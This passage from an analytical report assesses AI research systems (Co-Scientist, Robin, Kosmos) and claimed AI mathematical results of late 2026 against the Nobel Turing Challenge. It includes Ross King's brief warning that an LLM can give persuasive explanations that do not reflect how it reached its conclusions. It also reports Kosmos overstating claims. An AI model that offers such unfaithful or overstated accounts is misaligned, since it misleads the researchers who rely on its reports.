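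The objection is that much of this answer was already in print. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which described how these elements take phage tails in order to spread. At the time, the researchers thought an element could use tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

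His reply is reasonable, but it also makes the achievement smaller. Co-Scientist took a step that specialists had not taken in 2023, but it started from a paper that contained the central mechanism. It was also given a well-chosen question by people who knew a good answer existed. Because the finding was unpublished, the result is better evidence than rediscovering a textbook law, but it falls short of a prospective discovery.

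The results do not support the claim, made in a caption in the Nature paper, that laboratory experiments later verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Several of the drugs had little effect, the DNMT1 drug failed, and the gene-transfer experiments were done before Co-Scientist proposed its hypothesis.

### Robin's study of macular degeneration

In these studies, Co-Scientist mainly proposed ideas and experiments. FutureHouse designed Robin to also read the experimental results and use them to choose what to try next. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) list the specialised agents that FutureHouse had already released: Crow, Falcon and Owl for searching the literature, Phoenix for planning chemical syntheses, and Finch for analysing data. Robin coordinates three of them. Crow writes short literature summaries, Falcon longer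 ones, and Finch analyses the experiments.

In *Robin*, the preprint that first described the system, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted it with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. The disease is a leading cause of irreversible sight loss, with few treatments. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. An LLM judge compared the proposals in pairs and ranked first the proposal to strengthen phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear away waste.

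Robin then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs or compounds, and a second LLM-judged tournament ranked them. The researchers tested five of the top-ranked candidates. Robin had suggested measuring how well the cells engulfed fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. A person then uploaded the measurements and told Robin which kind of analysis to run.

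Finch writes its own analysis code, and its results vary from run to run. So Robin can start ten separate analyses of the same data and combine them into a consensus, which evens out random differences but does not remove a mistake that all ten share. In the first round, the compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

Robin recommended a follow-up experiment to measure changes in gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The researchers ran it, and Finch found a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Ghareeb and colleagues suggest *ABCA1* as a possible new drug target, but the experiment does not show whether the pump contributes to the treatment's benefit.

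For the second round, Robin suggested more drugs and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Finch's analysis found that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over untreated controls, but a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint mentions the lower figure only in brackets. Gating, the choice of which cells to count, is one possible source of such differences, and the researchers warn that it can affect the conclusions. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's findings, but for ripasudil the human analysis supports only the direction of the effect, not its size.

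The claim to novelty is also narrow. Other researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration and related diseases. When the team traced Robin's idea, they found that its search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in poorly performing cells from human donors. Ghareeb and colleagues claim that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form on the basis of that effect. If so, Robin connected a known effect with a disease in which phagocytosis is impaired, much as Co-Scientist did with phage tails. Such connections can help patients even when most of the biology is already known.

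FutureHouse made more modest claims about Robin in Nature than in its preprint. In the preprint, it said that Robin fully automated "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and had identified a "novel treatment". In the Nature version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026) claim to have fully automated only hypothesis generation and data analysis, and describe "promising therapeutic candidates". They also report that a second compound, KL001, worked in cells. In a note titled *Robin*, Ghareeb (2026) says that the study now includes validation in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue and are usually a more realistic test than long-established cell lines. Neither drug has yet gone through the animal studies and clinical trials that would show whether it helps people with the disease.

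### Kosmos and the audit of its statements

FutureHouse's commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, built a successor that does much more analysis but needs no new experiment. As Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos*, a scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and the system works for up to 12 hours without further input. In each cycle, it runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel. It adds summaries of the results to a "world model", a structured record that all the agents share, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, the system reads 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code and writes three or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

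To check the reports, the team took 102 statements from three of them and asked expert scientists to judge each one. The experts had to reproduce the analysis themselves or find support in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. Overall, 79.4% of the statements held up. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
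| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The last figure is the most important for an AI scientist, because a discovery is usually an interpretation of several results. It is also the least certain, since it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 36% and 77%. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the errors to Kosmos tending to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and report that it often states its claims too strongly. A typical discovery in a report consists of 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five would be wrong, and an expert would have to spend time finding them.

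The paper presents seven discoveries. Three reproduce findings that people had already made, and the others add evidence, a method or a new explanation. In one reproduction, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and reached the same conclusion as the researchers who had collected the data, whose study was unpublished at the time.

Kosmos's boldest new result concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos analysed gene activity in mice of different ages and found that vulnerable neurons there gradually become less active in expressing the genes for flippases, enzymes that keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. It proposed that these fats then reach the surface and act as an "eat-me" signal to the brain's immune cells. The pattern also appeared in data from human patients and, more weakly, in another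 group's mouse data. The people who checked the result relied partly on Edison's own data-analysis agent, and nobody has yet shown that losing flippases kills the neurons.

Collaborators estimated that a long Kosmos run did about six months of their work. However, they had prepared the data, and runs on the same question can produce different discoveries. In another of the seven cases, on the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, the team preferred the report from the 8th cycle to the one from the 35th. They rewrote the titles and summaries of the discoveries in the earlier report, then had Kosmos produce the final report from their version.

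### Where each system depended on people

The answers below, like those for The AI Scientist, are this report's own assessment.

| Question | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Scientists, in detail | People named the disease, and Robin chose the mechanism to target | Scientists, by supplying a dataset and an objective |
| Who supplied the decisive idea? | The system, but experts chose which ideas to test | Robin, building on a published effect | Kosmos, with some human selection and editing |
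| Who ran the experiment? | People | People, who also altered it | People had already collected the data, and Kosmos ran the analyses |
| Who interpreted the result? | Mainly people | Finch and Robin, following prompts from experts | Kosmos, with frequent errors |
| What checked the result? | Tests on cells and liver tissue, and earlier experiments on gene transfer | Tests on cells and a human re-analysis | Experts and other datasets |

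On King's scale, Co-Scientist and Robin fit level 2, because people repeatedly select, approve and pass on information. Kosmos comes close to level 3 if choosing an analysis of existing data counts as choosing an experiment. Years earlier, Adam reached level 3 on a far narrower problem, while the newer systems can start from a sentence and a library of papers.

### Links to automated laboratories

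According to Clinical Laboratory International, both Nature papers leave a firm connection to automated laboratories for future work. Google has since taken a first step by connecting Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin films from gases, as described in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026). Co-Scientist designed a safer chemical route to MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material that resembled them in key respects.

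The term "semi-automated" implies that people still had to carry out some of the steps. If so, a summary by the education site DAIR.AI goes too far in calling the work a closed loop. The work does bring Co-Scientist closer to choosing an experiment and learning from its physical result, which a team of biologists had to do in the leukaemia and liver studies.

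## How commentators have judged progress toward the 2050 goal

The three organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge disagree about how close its goal is. Kitano and King are optimistic, but Gil thinks the current focus on LLMs could delay success. Outside the group, opinions range from a forecast of success by 2030 to an accusation of hype. Most of these judgements predate autumn 2026, when AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science.

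### Kitano's recent statements

Kitano now makes a stronger claim than he did in 2021, when he called Adam and Eve highly automated but not autonomous. EPFL Alumni's *Creating the Engine for Scientific Discovery with AI* (2025), which announces one of his lectures, says that AI is beginning to make significant discoveries autonomously and is becoming more than a tool.

He also gave a talk at TED AI Vienna in 2025, "Let AI Be a Scientist", which is now on TED's website, according to Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano* (2026). A companion web page, *AI as a Scientist*, describes his plan in terms of trillions of data points, billions of hypotheses, millions of experiments and thousands of discoveries. On the page, Kitano repeats his argument that a machine can "ask every question", while a human scientist has to bet on a few.

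Kitano's own numbers make that difficult, because billions of hypotheses and millions of experiments leave roughly one experiment for every thousand hypotheses. Some method is therefore needed to group the hypotheses or choose between them. The page describes experimentation as the bottleneck and points to MANTA, an automated laboratory that Kitano's team has set up at OIST. King similarly warns in his August 2026 survey that a million software agents could produce far more hypotheses than laboratories can check.

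The companion page does not rate The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist or Robin. Kitano seems to have kept his old test of success. Sony CSL's *Interview with Hiroaki Kitano Featured in The Observer* announces an interview about the challenge. COINTURK FINANCE's *A.I. Scientists Could Win Future Nobel Prizes*, which appears to draw on that interview, quotes him as saying he would count it as a win if the Nobel committee made a rule to check whether candidates are human. A cautious committee could adopt such a rule before any machine had made a discovery worth a prize.

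### King's verdict and classification

King became more optimistic between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 he told AFP, for *Will artificial intelligence one day win a Nobel Prize?*, that AI was far from Nobel level and would need to be much more intelligent and understand the bigger picture. In October 2025 he told Nature, in the feature reprinted by Scientific American, that success was almost certain and that the question was "if it will take 50 years or 10". The longer estimate would put success around 2075, 25 years after the deadline. By August 2026, he considered progress "ahead of schedule".

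According to the same survey, no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the pace of progress and the second its current level, and 24 years remain until 2050. King argues that machines have already shown substantial ability at each main part of research, including proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and running them with robots. He thinks most of the remaining work is integrating those parts.

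King's list of milestones has no dates, so it is hard to check whether progress is ahead of schedule. The later milestones are also much harder than the early ones. They include changing how a problem is represented, inventing new kinds of experiment, and telling a failed theory from a failed experiment. Fast progress in reading papers and writing code is little help in predicting how long the later ones will take.

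King classifies The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and Robin as LLM-based agentic systems. He reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that integrate substantial parts of the scientific loop, and in his comparison of leading systems only Adam has that label. He names these limits:

- **The AI Scientist** works only in software and simulation. King also finds its insights mostly incremental and tightly bounded by the code it starts from. That criticism fits the 2024 version he cites better than version 2, which writes its own experimental code.
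- **Co-Scientist and Robin** share one entry. They lack a fully automated way to run physical experiments, and their LLMs can produce false statements. King describes how they revise their ideas as "iterative textual updating", which undersells Robin, since it chose its second round of drugs after analysing laboratory measurements.

King is not a neutral judge, because he is an organiser of the challenge and a classification that gives most weight to physical experiments favours the machine he built. But the emphasis on experiments is reasonable for a goal about empirical science, and his assessment of the LLM systems is more critical than their developers' publicity.

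### Forecasts from October 2025

Sam Rodriques, the chief executive of FutureHouse, made the most optimistic forecast in the Nature feature. He described three stages: AI as an assistant, AI that develops and evaluates its own hypotheses, and AI that asks its own questions and runs its own experiments. He expected a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize "by 2030 at the latest", most likely in materials science or in treating a disease such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's. FutureHouse is working towards the third stage, so he is forecasting the success of his own project. A treatment would need clinical trials, which leaves little time to show by 2030 that it works.

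Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepted that AI can speed up science but called it hype to claim that a machine will make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists. He argued that researchers work out basic principles partly from their experience of the world, while AI systems have only data about it. As examples of the problem, the feature describes one model that could predict how a planet orbits a star but had not learned the physical laws behind the orbit, and another that could find its way around New York City but could not produce an accurate street map.

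Gil wanted more work on meta-reasoning, a system's ability to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning. Such a system could judge which type of experiment would be most useful and revise its theories when new findings came in. She expected Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain far off if LLMs continued to crowd out other approaches, and thought a billion dollars of public money for fundamental research would speed up progress considerably.

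Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents and found that they could fully complete specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time. The success rate fell to 1% when the agents had to produce an idea, plan and run an experiment, and analyse the data for a full report. Failures at individual steps could explain the drop. If every step succeeded 70% of the time and the steps were independent, a project with 13 steps would succeed about 1% of the time (0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01). Small improvements in each step would make a large difference to the whole project, which would succeed about half the time at 95% per step. The result supports King's view that integration is the main problem, but the agents date from 2025 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

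At least one prediction about AI and the Nobel Prizes has already proved too cautious. In the 2024 AFP article, David Pendlebury of the analytics company Clarivate expected AI-assisted research to win a Nobel Prize within a decade, but thought it would be out of character for the jury to honour AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, so soon. Later that month, two of AlphaFold's developers shared half of the chemistry prize. However, they won it for building an AI system, while the Nobel Turing Challenge requires a discovery made by one.

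### The results of late 2026

The clearest recent example of a machine supplying the decisive idea concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem. The task is to decide whether n variables, each true or false, can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps refutes this, because o(n) eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. If the exponent were √n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000.

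*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days later. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) notes that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

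People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it in November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

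The third result required laboratory tests. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins to bind to five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

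King's survey appeared before all three results, so the comparison with his criteria below is this report's own.

| Criterion | 3-SAT algorithm | Riemann hypothesis | Protein designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Strong: OpenAI's computer-checked proof refutes the same hypothesis | Strong: computer-checked proof | Laboratory evidence of binding for about one design in nine |
| Novelty | Strong: many earlier results had assumed the opposite | Strong: open since 1859 | New proteins, but a task that specialised models already performed |
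| Autonomy | High for the core idea | Shared with the mathematician who guided the approach | Partial, with help from specialised models |
| Significance | High: many results about the difficulty of other problems lose their support | High: one of the most famous problems in mathematics | Unclear: binding is only an early step towards a medicine or other use |

The 3-SAT result is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can only repeat their training data, since a large body of published work assumed that no such algorithm existed. Kambhampati's argument about physical experience is unaffected, because neither mathematical problem required any. The protein result is more relevant to his argument, but an 11% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how existing methods would do on the same targets.

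### How much human guidance is allowed

The Riemann proof would qualify as a joint achievement under the organisers' looser wording from 2020, but probably not under the 2021 mission statement. Under King's criteria, the verdict would depend on who supplied the decisive idea. A full log of the work would settle that question, but Alpöge's remark about the finish line does not.

The 3-SAT algorithm comes closer, but the question was already well known to be important, so answering it does not show the strategic choice of topic that Kitano requires. On King's scale, a system answering a question set by people reaches level 3 at most, however good its answer.

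Several Nobel laureates doubt that humans can be removed from scientific discovery. In Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, the chemistry laureate Stefan Hell argues that someone must recognise when the AI is right, confirm the finding in the laboratory and make its importance known. The article compares an AI without such help to Leif Erikson, who reached North America centuries before Columbus but gets much less credit. Walter Gilbert, another chemistry laureate, is more sceptical because models learn from papers that contain errors or invented results. Two winners of the 2026 medicine prize say in AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026) that AI can lead to discoveries if researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely.

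King agrees that people are still better at choosing important questions and noticing when a problem has been badly framed, but he doesn't assume that adding a person always helps. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person often lowered performance. Most losses came in decision-making tasks, while gains were more likely in open-ended creative work. Research involves both, so the best division of labour probably differs between stages of a project.

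### Whether a proof counts

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and Kitano's original, biomedical goal would exclude both mathematical results. The broader 2021 version treats the prize as a symbol, so the missing category matters less. Mathematical work can also win a Nobel in another field. Roger Penrose shared the 2020 physics prize for showing that general relativity leads to the formation of black holes.

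King's criteria include formal proof as evidence of correctness, and he called an earlier mathematical result a key milestone. But he distinguishes an AI mathematician from an AI scientist, because a proof shows only what follows from a set of assumptions, not whether they describe the physical world.

In mathematics, as in machine learning, a system can try and reject a huge number of ideas quickly, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. The autumn results are good evidence that AI can originate important ideas, but weaker evidence that it will soon make discoveries in biology or chemistry, where each test takes time and materials.

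### Whether recombining known ideas is discovery

Co-Scientist's gene-transfer hypothesis and Robin's drug proposal both joined facts that had already been published. The information scientist Don Swanson did the same in 1986. Some papers had linked Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes, with thicker blood, and others had shown that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody had connected the two findings, and Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment.

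King considers such work potentially creative. He asks whether the system made a non-trivial contribution that changed what people could predict, explain or do. By that standard, the effect of combining the parts matters more than where they came from.

The mathematical milestone he describes is a good example. Paul Erdős had studied how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The proof used known results from algebraic number theory, a field that specialists had not expected to be relevant. Outside mathematicians checked and simplified it, and one of them, Tim Gowers, judged it worthy of the strongest journals. The proof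 was also a recombination, but it settled a question that experts had failed to answer for decades, while Robin's proposal has so far produced promising results in cells.

### The objection to the goal itself

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, question whether scientists should want automated discovery. According to the feature in Scientific American, they argued in a 2024 article that over-reliance on AI has already introduced more errors into science. They also warned that AI could crowd out other approaches, so that scientists "produce more but understand less". Messeri adds that AI is taking over tasks that junior scientists learn from, while research budgets are shrinking.

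Some recent successes illustrate this concern. Inga Strümke of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told AFP in 2024 that AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures are extremely useful but do not explain why they are correct. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long when Alpöge released it, far more than anyone could read. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a 76,000-line version posted five days later, so a machine's first answer may not be the easiest to understand that it can produce.

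King's requirement that people do better after learning from the machine can serve as a reply to Messeri and Crockett, though he does not present it as one. In a 2018 study that he cites, people could not reliably work out a rule from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a machine had learned. That machine used formal logic, so the study does not show that explanations from LLMs have the same effect. King also warns that an LLM can give a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

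Kitano would answer the worry about crowding out by saying that machines can explore the many subjects people neglect. Whether they do depends on how developers build them. King notes that a model trained to predict existing papers is rewarded for agreeing with them, and recommends combining systems that use different data and methods so that they disagree.

King largely shares Messeri's concern about the training of young scientists. Someone who has never analysed raw data may not notice when an automated analysis is misleading, and people will have fewer chances to practise just as the cases left to them become harder. He proposes redesigning scientific education instead of preserving routine work for its own sake. Universities would then have to change their training before the older skills disappear.
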